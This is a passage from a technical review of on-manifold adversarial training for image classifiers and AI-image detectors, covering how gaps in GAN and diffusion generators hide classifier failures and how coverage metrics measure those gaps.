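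|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Pixel attacks | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| Latent attacks, one step | 80.77 | 0.03 | 20.19 |
| Latent attacks, five steps | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 |
| Both, five steps | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 |

Training on latent attacks raised accuracy on unattacked images by three to six points, while training on pixel attacks lowered it slightly. The weaker, one-step search gave a larger gain than the stronger one.

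Robustness to latent attacks improved greatly but remained low. Even after five-step training, the latent attack fooled the classifier on about 65% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. Some of these apparent errors may have been correct answers, because a single StyleGAN generated all ten classes and the search could have changed an image's true class. The small radius makes this less likely, but Lin and colleagues report no human check of the labels.

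### Why pixel attacks still work

The earlier three-pixel example shows why accuracy under a pixel attack stays near zero. Because the first and third pixels of every generated image are equal, the classifier's weights of 3, 1 and −2 give those images the same scores as weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 would. But a pixel attack with a budget of 0.1 can lower the score by 0.6 with the first set of weights and by only 0.2 with the second, so an attack on an image that scores 0.5 succeeds only against the first set.

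On-manifold training doesn't favor the second classifier, because both have the same loss on every image that latent search can find. It also can't turn one into the other. Each gradient step changes a weight in proportion to its pixel. The first and third pixels are always equal, so their weights change by the same amount, and the difference of 5 between those weights remains however long training lasts. A pixel attack changes the two pixels separately, and training on the resulting images reduces the difference between their weights.

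Real networks are not linear, but their training data leave many more directions unconstrained. Xiao and colleagues' results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 follow the same pattern as those on OM-ImageNet. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) also reports that training language models on diffusion-generated prompts alone left other attacks effective.

### Training on both kinds of attack

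Lin and colleagues' remedy, dual manifold adversarial training, adds the two losses together:

min over θ of Σ { max over δ of L(f(G(w) + δ), y) + max over λ of L(f(G(w + λ)), y) },

where w is an image's code, δ a change to its pixels and λ a change to its code. Compared with training on pixel attacks alone, this cost one point of accuracy under the pixel attack and gained more than 13 points under the latent attack. Compared with five-step latent training, it gave up seven points under the latent attack. The result was similar with TRADES. Adding latent attacks raised accuracy under latent attack from 8.92% to 26.82% and lowered accuracy under pixel attack from 46.06% to 42.57%.

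The more interesting test used attacks that were in neither kind of training. These attacks search for the most damaging pattern of fog, snow, elastic warping, striped "Gabor" noise or JPEG compression, or for a pixel change whose overall length (its ℓ2 norm) is limited. Lin and colleagues ran them on the projected test images and on the original photographs. The table compares pixel training with dual training, in percent:

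| Attack | Projected images, pixel training | Projected images, dual training | Original photographs, pixel training | Original photographs, dual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.31 | 77.96 | 71.08 | 74.72 |
| Pixel attack used in training | 38.88 | 37.86 | 37.32 | 34.63 |
| Fog | 19.76 | 31.78 | 23.28 | 36.25 |
| Snow | 46.39 | 51.19 | 45.88 | 50.56 |
| Elastic warping | 50.32 | 56.09 | 46.72 | 54.14 |
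| Gabor noise | 50.43 | 51.61 | 46.17 | 45.39 |
| JPEG | 10.23 | 14.31 | 9.00 | 13.29 |
| ℓ2 | 41.98 | 51.36 | 39.72 | 48.42 |

Part of the dually trained network's advantage comes from its higher starting accuracy. On projected images, it was clearly more robust to fog, keeping 41% of its original accuracy compared with 27% for the pixel-trained network. With snow the figures were 66% and 63%, and with Gabor noise the pixel-trained network kept slightly more of its accuracy.

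The results for the network trained only on latent attacks help explain this. With five-step training, its accuracy was higher than the pixel-trained network's under fog (22.39%) and almost as high under elastic warping (48.74%). Its accuracy was only 5.19% under Gabor noise and 0.49% under the JPEG attack. Latent training seems to help with broad, smooth changes like those a generator makes, while defending against fine patterns requires training on pixels.

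### What the projection removes

OM-ImageNet has an exact manifold only because Lin and colleagues altered the images. Where StyleGAN couldn't reproduce an object or texture, inversion replaced it with the nearest thing StyleGAN could generate. They altered the test set in the same way as the training set, so results on it can't reveal failures on anything that inversion removed.

The range is also wider than StyleGAN's usual output. To reconstruct images more closely, Lin and colleagues used an extended latent space, in which each layer of the generator can receive its own code. StyleGAN's training doesn't cover most combinations of codes, so an image can be "exactly on the manifold" in this sense and still not look real.

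Lin and colleagues also tested the networks on the original photographs, which contain details missing from the projected images. Without an attack, the ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell from 74.72% on projected images to 67.21% on the originals. On the originals, the networks trained on latent attacks reached 79.15% when trained with one-step search and 73.88% with five-step search, so their advantage did not depend on testing with projected images. But all these networks were trained on projected images. The comparison doesn't include a network trained on the original photographs, which is what most people would use, so it doesn't show that on-manifold training improves on normal practice. The paper also reports no latent attacks on the originals, because a latent search would first have to replace each photograph with its projection.

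### Penalizing changes that leave the manifold

In *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) modify the pixel attack instead of combining two attacks. They train on unbalanced datasets, in which the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest. For each class, a small generator produces features, which are the numbers in the classifier's last layer before its decision. The attack is penalized when an image's features are far from anything the generator for its class can produce.

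On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, the penalty raised accuracy under a strong set of pixel attacks from 25.9% to 27.6%, and from 12.1% to 15.8% on the rarest classes. A second change, which spreads the classifier's weights for different classes evenly, gave 28.6% on its own and 34.6% when combined with the penalty.

This penalty probably does not measure distance from a manifold. The generator's training objective, as Xian and colleagues write it, is to minimize the squared distance between G(z) and the features of a real image, with the code z and the image chosen independently. Since the code carries no information about the image, the best G outputs the class average for every code. A generator that minimized this objective would reduce the manifold to a single point, and the penalty would only keep attacked images near the class average. That may help rare classes, but it would discourage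 the varied examples that on-manifold training is supposed to provide.

Diffusion models can also support pixel training without a search for failures. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds synthetic images, as is usual, but also trains classifiers to match a diffusion model's internal representations, which consistently improved norm-bounded training.

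### Detectors of AI-made images

On-manifold training is well suited to detectors that distinguish generated images from real photographs. Every image a generator produces is fake, so searching over its codes can't change the true label. The generator's range is also exactly, rather than approximately, the set of fakes it can make. The difficulty is recognizing fakes from other generators.

Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, attacked detectors trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They kept the text prompt fixed and changed only the starting noise, taking up to 100 gradient steps, until the detector classified the image as real. They collected six such images for each of 1,000 prompts and added the 6,000 images to the training data, labelled as fake. They ran the search once, before retraining, rather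 than in a loop as Stutz and colleagues did.

The best detector was based on CLIP and retrained with LoRA, a method that adds a small number of trainable weights to an otherwise fixed network. Its average accuracy on images from eight generators rose from 79.20% to 94.63%. On images from BigGAN, which works very differently from Stable Diffusion, it rose from 57.53% to 97.34%. Retraining the same kind of detector on pixel attacks gave an average accuracy of at most 83.49%, so LoRA alone doesn't explain the improvement. However, the comparison doesn't include a detector retrained on 6,000 new Stable Diffusion images generated without a search, so part of the gain may come from the extra images rather than from their being hard to detect.

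The benefit varied with the network and how it was retrained. Retraining only CLIP's final layer gave an average accuracy of 84.07%, and retraining all its weights gave 84.98%. A ResNet-50 detector's average accuracy rose from 70.18% to 74.13%, but its accuracy on images from its own generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, fell from 99.30% to 84.11%.

Zhou and colleagues also repeated the attack on 100 prompts. It succeeded 75% of the time against the original CLIP detector, 57% after retraining the final layer and 25% after retraining with LoRA. The detectors that resisted the attack better also generalized better to other generators, as Stutz and colleagues' account would suggest, though this comparison covers only three detectors.

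Tests on newer images gave mixed results. On a benchmark that Zhou and colleagues built mainly from Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 images, the best detector scored 96.78%, against 73.54% for the best rival. That benchmark contains only generated images, so a detector that labeled everything fake would score 100%. On Chameleon, which mixes real photographs with AI-made images collected online, the detector recognized 90.17% of the real images but only 33.93% of the fakes.

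### Generating hard examples as training proceeds

Diffusion guidance can also produce images that a classifier finds difficult but doesn't necessarily get wrong. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, steer sampling toward images with a high value of

H = −Σ f(y | x) log f(y | x),

the entropy of the classifier's answer. H is zero when the classifier is certain and highest when it considers all classes equally likely. The classifier first trains on ordinary images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Whenever its accuracy on a real validation set stops improving, the diffusion model generates a new batch of images that the current classifier is unsure about, and training continues on the enlarged set.

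Guiding the generator toward hard images reduced the number of synthetic images needed for training. On a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, 400,000 guided images gave the same accuracy as 3 million generated in advance. With all 1,000 classes, 640,000 images did better than 13 million. Guidance makes each image take 1.82 times as long to generate, but it still required about one-fifth as much computation as generating a large pool and keeping only the hardest images.

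Real photographs remained much better for ordinary accuracy, as the results for 1,000 classes show. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Accuracies are in percent:

| Training data | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million real photographs | 82.6 | 44.6 | 29.4 |
| 64 million synthetic images, generated in advance | 54 | 52.5 | 9.4 |
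| 9.1 million synthetic images, guided | 55.1 | 57.2 | 13.4 |

Training on the guided images helped most on renditions, where the classifier scored more than 12 points higher than one trained on real photographs. It helped less on ImageNet-A, a set of naturally hard photographs, where the classifier trained on real photographs was more than twice as accurate.

Stronger guidance improved accuracy up to a point, after which the added images hurt it. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues think that images the classifier is very uncertain about include harmful outliers. A picture halfway between two classes also has high entropy, and training on it with a single label teaches the classifier something false.

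The hard images also changed during training. For "school bus", the early ones had odd colours or were nearly grey, while later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints. Images tended to be easier for earlier versions of the classifier than for the version they were generated against. A fixed collection of failures, such as the 6,000 images in Zhou and colleagues' study, can therefore become outdated as the classifier learns.

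Work on self-driving cars uses similar loops because dangerous situations are rare in ordinary driving data. In *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), a diffusion model generates dangerous but realistic behaviour by other vehicles, and the driving system's results determine which scenarios it trains on next. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) formulates this training as a min-max problem, in which the generator minimises the driving system's expected score. The paper cautions that solving this problem without further limits can prevent the driving system from learning well, partly because its ability to handle different scenarios keeps changing during training.

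## How do gaps in a generator hide failures?

A latent search can only find failures on inputs that the generator can produce. If the generator leaves out some kind of real data, the search misses every failure on that data, and on-manifold training corrects none of them. Generators are most likely to leave out rare data, and classifiers have usually had few training examples of it.

### What training charges for an omission

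Researchers call a cluster of similar data, such as sevens with a crossbar, a mode. Training a generator means reducing some measure of the difference between the real distribution p and the generator's distribution q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common choice, and it has two directions:

D(p‖q) = average over real data of log(p/q)

D(q‖p) = average over generated data of log(q/p)

D(p‖q) penalizes omissions, because it becomes infinite if the generator's distribution q gives no probability to something that occurs in the real data. D(q‖p) becomes infinite if the generator produces something that never occurs in the real data, so it penalizes unreal outputs. A missing mode barely affects D(q‖p), which is an average over generated images, because none of those images come from that mode.

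Suppose that one mode makes up 2% of the real data. The table gives the cost of three faults in nats, the unit for natural logarithms:

| Fault in the generator | D(p‖q) | D(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| The 2% mode is 100 times too rare | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| The 2% mode is missing | infinite | 0.02 |
| 2% of outputs are unreal | 0.02 | infinite |

Even D(p‖q) stays small as long as the mode doesn't disappear completely. When the mode is 100 times too rare, its images add 0.02 × log 100, or about 0.09 nats. The other images become slightly too probable, which subtracts about 0.02 nats. A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 pixel values, so the net increase is about 0.00002 nats per value. A slight improvement in the texture of common images could reduce D(p‖q) by more than that.

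VAEs and many diffusion models have training objectives related to D(p‖q). These objectives encourage the generator to give every training image some probability, but only weakly encourage it to produce a rare mode as often as it should.

A high score for sample quality does not rule out gaps in a generator. *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) tested normalizing flows, which are generators whose computations can run in both directions. On one problem, two training methods reached only about half of the modes but scored above 0.97 out of 1 on a measure of sample quality.

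### Why GANs drop modes

A GAN's generator never receives the training data directly. Goodfellow points out that everything it learns about the data comes through the discriminator, whose ratings affect the generator only through the images it makes.

An ideal discriminator estimates the probability that an image x is real as

p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Suppose that the generator omits the 2% mode but otherwise matches the data. Each image it makes is then slightly too common, with q = p/0.98, and the discriminator estimates a 49.5% probability that the image is real, compared with 50% for a perfect generator. The estimate is the same for all these images, so no small change to any of them would raise it. An unreal image gets an estimate of zero, which provides a strong training signal to change it. The missing images would get 100%, but the generator makes none of them, so that estimate never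 affects its training.

In practice, discriminators also have limited capacity. Only half of the images a discriminator trains on are real, so the missing mode, which is 2% of the real images, makes up 1% of the total, and learning to recognize it lowers the loss very little. *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (Yazici, Foo and colleagues, 2020) cites theoretical work that links low discriminator capacity to mode dropping. The mode also appears irregularly during training, since a batch of 50 real images has a 36% chance of containing no example of it.

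Many researchers blamed mode dropping on the GAN objective, which in its usual form behaves somewhat like D(q‖p). Goodfellow argues that the objective is not the main cause, because GANs trained to minimize an approximation of D(p‖q) still drop modes. GANs also often produce fewer modes than their capacity allows, which neither direction of the divergence favours.

Goodfellow suspects instead that the training procedure causes the gaps. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by mapping every code to the one image that the discriminator rates most realistic. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, and the generator moves to another. In a two-dimensional test Goodfellow describes, a GAN cycled through the modes one at a time and never covered them all at once.

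Experiments by Yazici and colleagues support this view. They kept the objective but removed most of the randomness from training by using very large batches and one fixed code for each of 12,800 training images. To measure mode dropping, they took training images and found the closest generated image to each. On CIFAR-10, the average difference per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, was 4.9 with batches of 3,200 and 29.5 with batches of 50. Adding noise to the codes raised the difference to 32.2, even with the large batches.

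The generator with the least randomness dropped almost nothing because it had nearly memorized the training images. It would be little use for a latent search, which needs realistic images outside the training set.

### Rare data in diffusion models

Diffusion models have no discriminator, but they have a different difficulty with rare modes. Their networks learn the gradient of the log-density, ∇ log p(x). Inside a well-separated mode that makes up a share π of the data, the density is π times the mode's own density, so

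log p(x) = log π + log p_mode(x).

The gradient of log π is zero, so the network can learn exactly what the mode looks like without learning how common it is. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) describes this as a blindness of the training method. The blindness is partial, because heavy noise makes the modes overlap, and the gradient then depends on their shares. *Weighting Schedules Govern What and When Score-Based Generative Models Learn* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a small network trained at a single noise level. The network learned the imbalance between two modes when trained near the noise level where they merge, but not when trained at another level.

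This difficulty need not produce gaps in practice. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) found that diffusion models recovered the right proportions in mixtures of two modes.

The time needed to learn a rare mode may matter more. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) trained a small network on two classes of handwritten digits and varied the weight of one class in the loss. As the weight fell, the time needed to learn that class grew as a power law with an exponent of 0.749, so a class with a tenth of the weight takes about 5.6 times as long to learn, and one with a hundredth about 31 times. Training that stops when the common images look good may therefore stop too early for the rare ones. However, *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*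 (2026) found that the order in which diffusion models learn classes depends mainly on the data's statistical properties, especially how much examples vary within each class.

A generator can also produce images of a class but miss most of its variety. In *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025), an ordinary diffusion model trained on unbalanced data produced near-copies of training images for the rare classes. Searching the latent space of such a model would mostly test the classifier on images it had already learned.

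In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) found a gap that counting classes would not reveal. They repeatedly retrained an image generator on real clothing pictures mixed with its own outputs, some of which they had altered with noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the outputs as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their reference share. The noise had turned other items into images that the classifier labelled as bags, and had made the original bags less typical.

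### What a failed search leaves open

Let M be the set of real inputs and R the generator's range, and suppose that people have discarded any unreal or mislabelled examples. Then

highest loss found ≤ highest loss on R ∩ M ≤ highest loss on M.

R ∩ M is the set of real inputs that the generator can produce. The first inequality holds because the search may miss the worst of them, and the second because the generator may leave out real inputs that are even worse. The search therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst loss over real data. A single valid failure proves that the classifier fails on at least one realistic input. If the search finds no failures, the classifier may be reliable, or the generator or the search may have missed the failures.

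The bound applies to the worst loss, not to success rates, which can be higher or lower on generated images than on real ones. For an average, the uncertainty depends on the size of the gap. If a generator reproduces a share c of the data in the right proportions, and the classifier's error rate on that share is e, then its error rate on all the data lies between

ce and ce + (1 − c).

If the generator covers c = 98% of the data and the error rate on that part is e = 0.2%, the error rate on the missing 2% could be anything from zero to 100%, so the overall error rate is between 0.2% and 2.2%.

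### A rare mode that training never reaches

Suppose, as an invented example, that training relies on such a generator and that 200 of 10,000 images belong to a rare mode. An image counts as a failure if a latent search starting from it with a perfect generator would find a mistake. Before training, the failure rate is 30% for the rare mode and 1% for the other images.

The actual generator omits the rare mode. On-manifold training with this generator reduces the failure rate on the other images to 0.2% and leaves the rare mode unchanged:

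| | Failures among 200 rare images | Failures among 9,800 other images | True failure rate | Rate measured with the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 98 | 1.58% | 1.0% |
| After training | 60 | 20 | 0.80% | 0.2% |

Training removes four fifths of the failures measured on the generator's samples, which makes the classifier look almost perfect, but only about half of the failures on real data. The classifier still fails on 30% of images from the rare mode, and these images now account for three quarters of all failures, up from 38%. The overall failure rate on real data also improves, so someone would have to examine the rare images separately to discover the problem.

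The rare mode may not stay at exactly 30%. Training could improve the classifier's performance on rare images if they share useful features with common ones, or worsen it if the classifier comes to rely on features that only the common images have.

Starting the search from real images doesn't avoid the problem, because inversion may turn a seven with a crossbar into a plain one. The tester then records the result for the plain seven as the result for the original image. A large inversion error would be a warning, but only if someone checks the error on rare images, not just the average error.

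### Search settings that add to the gap

A search usually covers less than the generator's full range, partly because many searches limit the code. For example, about 95% of single numbers in a standard normal code lie between −2 and 2, but all ten numbers in a ten-number code do so only 63% of the time. With 100 numbers, the figure is 1%.

Stutz and colleagues applied this limit to codes of ten numbers. They describe it as matching a truncated normal distribution for their VAE-GANs, so it may have excluded little that those generators had learned. For a generator trained on the full normal distribution, the same limit would exclude 37% of codes. Many of these would give images much like those from codes just inside the limit, but a rare mode can lie entirely outside it. For example, if the mode occupies the 2% of codes whose first number exceeds 2.05, a limit of 2 removes all of it.

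The search radius is a much tighter restriction. Stutz and colleagues let each number in a code change by at most 0.3. Even at the centre of the distribution, where codes are most common, a box of that size contains only about one code in 1.9 million. Their 2,500 searches could therefore cover at most 0.13% of the distribution, even if they had all shared one latent space. A small radius suits their purpose of testing the surroundings of real images, but a low success rate is no evidence about codes outside these boxes.

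Truncation has a similar effect when a search starts from random codes. GAN users often truncate a code by redrawing its extreme numbers or pulling it toward the average, because images from the centre of the latent space tend to look better. This removes unusual images along with flawed ones.

Guidance strength plays a similar role in diffusion models. Most text-to-image models amplify the effect of the prompt by a factor γ, where γ = 1 means no amplification. Adversarial guidance builds on this class term, and Collins and colleagues used a total strength of 7.5. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found that the diversity of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images on ImageNet classes fell as γ rose from 3.5 to 7.5.

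*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) explains this loss of diversity in three stages. Early in sampling, when the image is mostly noise, guidance pulls it toward the average of the class, which lies closer to the common modes. Next, the image settles into one mode. At this stage, guidance doesn't change which images lead to the rare mode, but the earlier pull has left few such images. In the last stage, guidance reduces the variation within each mode.

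Some adversarial attacks apply the classifier's gradient only in the later steps of generation. By then, guidance toward the class may already have steered the image away from a rare mode, so the attack would search for failures among common images. This is an inference from the two lines of research, since Jin and colleagues did not test any attacks.

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derive a formula for the effect in a simplified model. Their equations can be applied to a class with two well-separated modes on opposite sides of the overall average, one of which makes up 2% of the class. In one dimension, the starting noise leads to the rare mode only if it exceeds 2.05√γ, so the mode's share of the outputs is

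1 − Φ(2.05√γ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as before. The share is 2% without amplification, 0.18% at γ = 2 and 0.002% at γ = 4. A search over the starting noise could still reach the rare mode, but it would have to move the noise to values that almost never occur in ordinary sampling.

Real models may lose less. Pfrommer and colleagues tested the image generator FLUX on prompts whose outputs divided almost evenly between two modes, such as an animal facing left or right. Stronger guidance favoured one mode, as their theory predicts, but the other did not disappear. They didn't test modes that were rare to begin with, for which the formula predicts the greatest loss.

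The optimizer can also narrow the search by returning to the same failures. Suppose 90% of random starts lead to one failure and 1% to another. A search that stops at its first success, like the one Stutz and colleagues use, will end at the second failure only about once in 91 successes. On-manifold training partly corrects this, because the second failure becomes easier to find once the classifier has learned to handle the first. But training doesn't help the search reach failures outside the generator's range.

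### One generator for training and testing

If the same generator supplies both the training examples and the test, both have the same gaps. Training improves the classifier on images the generator can produce, and the test measures it on those images. In the example with the rare mode, repeating the test with more starting codes or more gradient steps would only make the 0.2% more precise.

This objection applies to several results for on-manifold training. OM-ImageNet, for instance, uses the same StyleGAN for the training images, the test images and the latent attacks. Accuracy on real data that has not passed through the generator is better evidence. On such data, the accuracy gains Stutz and colleagues found shrank as their generators got worse.

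A study of ordinary training shows how large the difference between the two kinds of test can be. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, generated images of 200 ImageNet classes with 13 text-to-image models, using only the class names as prompts. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100,000 images from each model, then tested it on new images from the same model and on real photographs. These are the accuracies for six of the models, in percent:

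| Source of training images | New images from the same source | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 79.6 | 45.5 |
| SDXL Turbo (2023) | 99.2 | 10.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 92.6 | 39.4 |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| Lumina 2 (2025) | 93.3 | 24.7 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 97.9 | 9.9 |

A ResNet-50 trained on real photographs scored 73.0% on real photographs. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures scored nearly perfectly on images from the same generator but got nine out of ten real photographs wrong. Among the generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced the best classifier for real photographs, even though that classifier scored third-lowest of the 13 on images from its own source. Choosing a classifier by its score on generated images would have ruled out the one that worked best on real photographs.

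Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that the newer models tended to produce tightly clustered images that left many real photographs without a close match. This missing variety is only part of the explanation, because they also found faults in fine texture. When the researchers converted all images to depth maps, which contain shapes but no textures, the gap between synthetic and real training data narrowed. The autoencoders inside these models account for little of the gap, since passing real training photographs through them lowered accuracy on real photographs only from 73.0% to about 70%.

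Longer prompts based on descriptions of real photographs recovered some of the variety and improved accuracy on real photographs. The models could therefore generate some of the missing images, but short prompts rarely produced them. A latent search might also reach some of these images, so it could miss fewer than these figures suggest.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained on ordinary outputs and measured ordinary accuracy. The studies of guidance and rare data measured diversity, proportions or learning times. None of these studies ran an adversarial search. By definition, a search misses failures outside the generator's range, but these studies only support an inference about how many failures current generators hide this way. A direct test would be to remove a known kind of image from a generator's training data, search the generator for failures, train a classifier on them, and measure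 the classifier's errors on the removed kind.

The closest experiment of this sort comes from planning. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies planners that choose actions by simulating them in a learned model of the world. In one task, a cart can roll left toward a small reward or right toward a large one, but a wall blocks the way to the right. The learned model passes its test if it correctly predicts a sample of random runs.

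If a random run hits the wall with probability r, then N independent runs all miss it with probability

(1 − r)ᴺ.

For the most distant wall, r was 0.24%, so a test of 100 runs would miss it 79% of the time. When the test misses the wall, a model without the wall passes perfectly. When Aguilar Martín gave such a model to the planner, the planner drove the cart into the wall and left it there in every episode.

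The planner made the omission more harmful because it sought out the situations that the test had missed. Only 1.9% of the situations it simulated were in the region where the test could rule out an error as large as the missing wall. A classifier doesn't choose its inputs, so a missing mode would normally do harm only as often as the mode occurs. But an attacker who can choose the inputs could do much more damage by searching for failures among real images that the generator leaves out.

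## How can missing coverage be measured and reduced?

Most tests of coverage compare a generator's outputs with real data, because the outputs alone don't show what is missing. These tests can reveal large gaps, but they often miss rare kinds of input. Most of them also don't involve the classifier under test, so they don't show whether it fails on the missing inputs.

### Precision and recall

A single score such as FID combines two faults, unrealistic images and missing variety. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, measure them separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real data. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generator. They estimate recall in three steps:

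1. A trained network turns 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images into lists of features.
2. Each generated image gets a sphere, just large enough to reach its third-nearest generated neighbour.
3. Recall is the share of real images that lie inside at least one sphere.

Recall uses spheres around the generated images, while precision uses spheres around the real ones. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that BigGAN's "lemon" and "broccoli" classes had good FIDs but very low recall. Real images in these classes vary little, so a generator's images can miss much of the variation and still be close to the real data.

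However, the spheres can be much too large. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes a generator that produces only two images, the two training images farthest apart. If each sphere extends to the nearest other generated image, both spheres contain the whole training set, so precision and recall are perfect.

*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposed a metric called Coverage, which counts how many of the spheres drawn around real images contain a generated image. The score can be too high. Suppose six real images lie close together and each one's sphere reaches its fifth-nearest real neighbour. A single generated image in the middle falls inside all six spheres, so all six images count as covered.

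Two newer metrics address this problem. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) counts how many generated images each sphere contains and calibrates the result so that a score of 0.8 corresponds to a set of 80% good images and 20% useless ones. *CADMA* (2026) pairs each generated image with at most one real image, so only one of the six would count. In CADMA's tests where the correct score was known, the average error was 0.213 for recall, 0.209 for Coverage, 0.035 for Salvy and colleagues' metric and 0.027 for CADMA's own.

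*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six recall-type metrics with simple checks on artificial data. One check removed nine of ten modes. Recall passed when the modes disappeared one at a time but failed when all nine faded together, while coverage passed both versions. All six metrics depended on the size of the dataset, and Räisä and colleagues concluded that none can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. Salvy and colleagues later ran the same checks on their own metric, which passed both versions of the mode-removal check but failed the checks on dataset size.

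Other recent tests give further reasons for caution. *M3-Score* (2026) reports that Coverage fell as expected when up to 80% of generated radiology images were removed at random, but this doesn't show that Coverage detects the loss of one particular kind of image. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) divided a dataset into ten clusters and deleted half of the cluster whose loss changed the overall average least. The Fréchet test and every other test it tried rarely detected the deletion.

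These metrics also rely on random samples, so they can miss outputs that a latent search can reach but random sampling almost never produces. A coverage score can even rise as the generator's range of outputs shrinks. Salvy and colleagues truncated the latent codes of a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms. Moderate truncation raised their coverage score because more images landed in the densest parts of the data, and only stronger truncation lowered it.

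### Counting distinct outputs

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated how many different images a GAN can produce. Their test relies on the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of only 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday. If a generator has N equally likely outputs, the chance of a duplicate among s samples is about

1 − exp(−s²/2N).

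A duplicate becomes likely when s is close to √N. Arora and Zhang had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs in each sample, then checked those pairs by eye for near-duplicates.

For a standard GAN trained on celebrity faces, a batch of about 400 samples had an even chance of containing a duplicate. That suggests the GAN could produce roughly 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the roughly 200,000 photographs in the dataset. A GAN trained together with an encoder needed about 1,000 samples, which suggests a million distinct faces. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the batch size needed was 500 for ships but only 50 for cars, which suggests about 2,500 distinct cars. The duplicates were not copies of training images, so the GANs lacked variety even though they had not memorized the data.

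The test doesn't reveal what is missing. A generator could produce a million different sevens, none with a crossbar. One very common output can also make the estimate too low. If a single image makes up 10% of the outputs, 20 samples will contain it at least twice 61% of the time, however varied the rest are. The test needs sharp images, and Arora and Zhang could not apply it reliably to a VAE because the faces it generated were too blurry to compare.

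### Training on generated images and testing on real ones

In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) replaced every ImageNet training image with a generated image of the same class. They trained a ResNet-50 on the replacements and tested it on real photographs. If the generator matched the data, accuracy would be about the same as with real training images.

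Accuracy was 73.09% with real images but only 42.65% with images from BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN at the time. For four classes (balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula), the BigGAN-deep images gave zero accuracy. FID scores had shown little sign of such a problem. Ravuri and Vinyals also passed real photographs through the autoencoder of VQ-VAE-2, a type of VAE. The reconstructions looked almost identical to the originals and gave 69.90% accuracy, but their FID was worse than that of one set of BigGAN-deep images that gave only 39.07%.

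This test can identify the classes a generator handles badly, but not the reason. The comparison of 13 text-to-image models described earlier used a similar design, and faults in texture accounted for part of the loss. A high score doesn't prove coverage either, since a generator that copied its training set would match the real data. The test is also poor at detecting missing rare modes within a class. A mode that makes up 1% of a class can change the accuracy for that class by at most one percentage point, and the classifier may recognize it anyway because it resembles common images.

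### Listing the missing objects

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for specific omissions in generated scenes. They used a segmentation network to assign every pixel to one of 336 kinds of object, then compared the pixel totals for each kind across 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. They summarized the differences in a score that works like FID but uses the area of each object. Three GANs trained on bedrooms scored 428.4, 85.2 and 22.6, from worst to best. Two samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.57, so even the best GAN had a measurable gap. It produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

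Bau and colleagues then inverted individual photographs to see what the generator did with the missing objects. A poor reconstruction can mean that the generator can't produce the image or that the inversion failed. To tell which, they inverted only the later layers of the generator. Those layers can produce everything the whole generator can, so if they can't reproduce an object, the whole generator can't either. The method reconstructed the generator's own images almost perfectly, which suggests that large errors on real photographs come from the generator. This result is strong evidence but not proof, because the search penalized unusual inputs to the later layers.

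The missing objects were left out entirely rather than drawn badly. When people stood in front of a church, the reconstruction showed a plausible church without them. A seven might lose its crossbar in the same way.

The object counts include only what the segmentation network can recognize, so they would not show whether the generative model leaves out a pose, an unusual kind of lighting or sevens with a crossbar.

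### Following real failures through the generator

A more direct test for the purposes of latent search starts from real inputs that the classifier gets wrong and measures how many of those failures the generator can reproduce:

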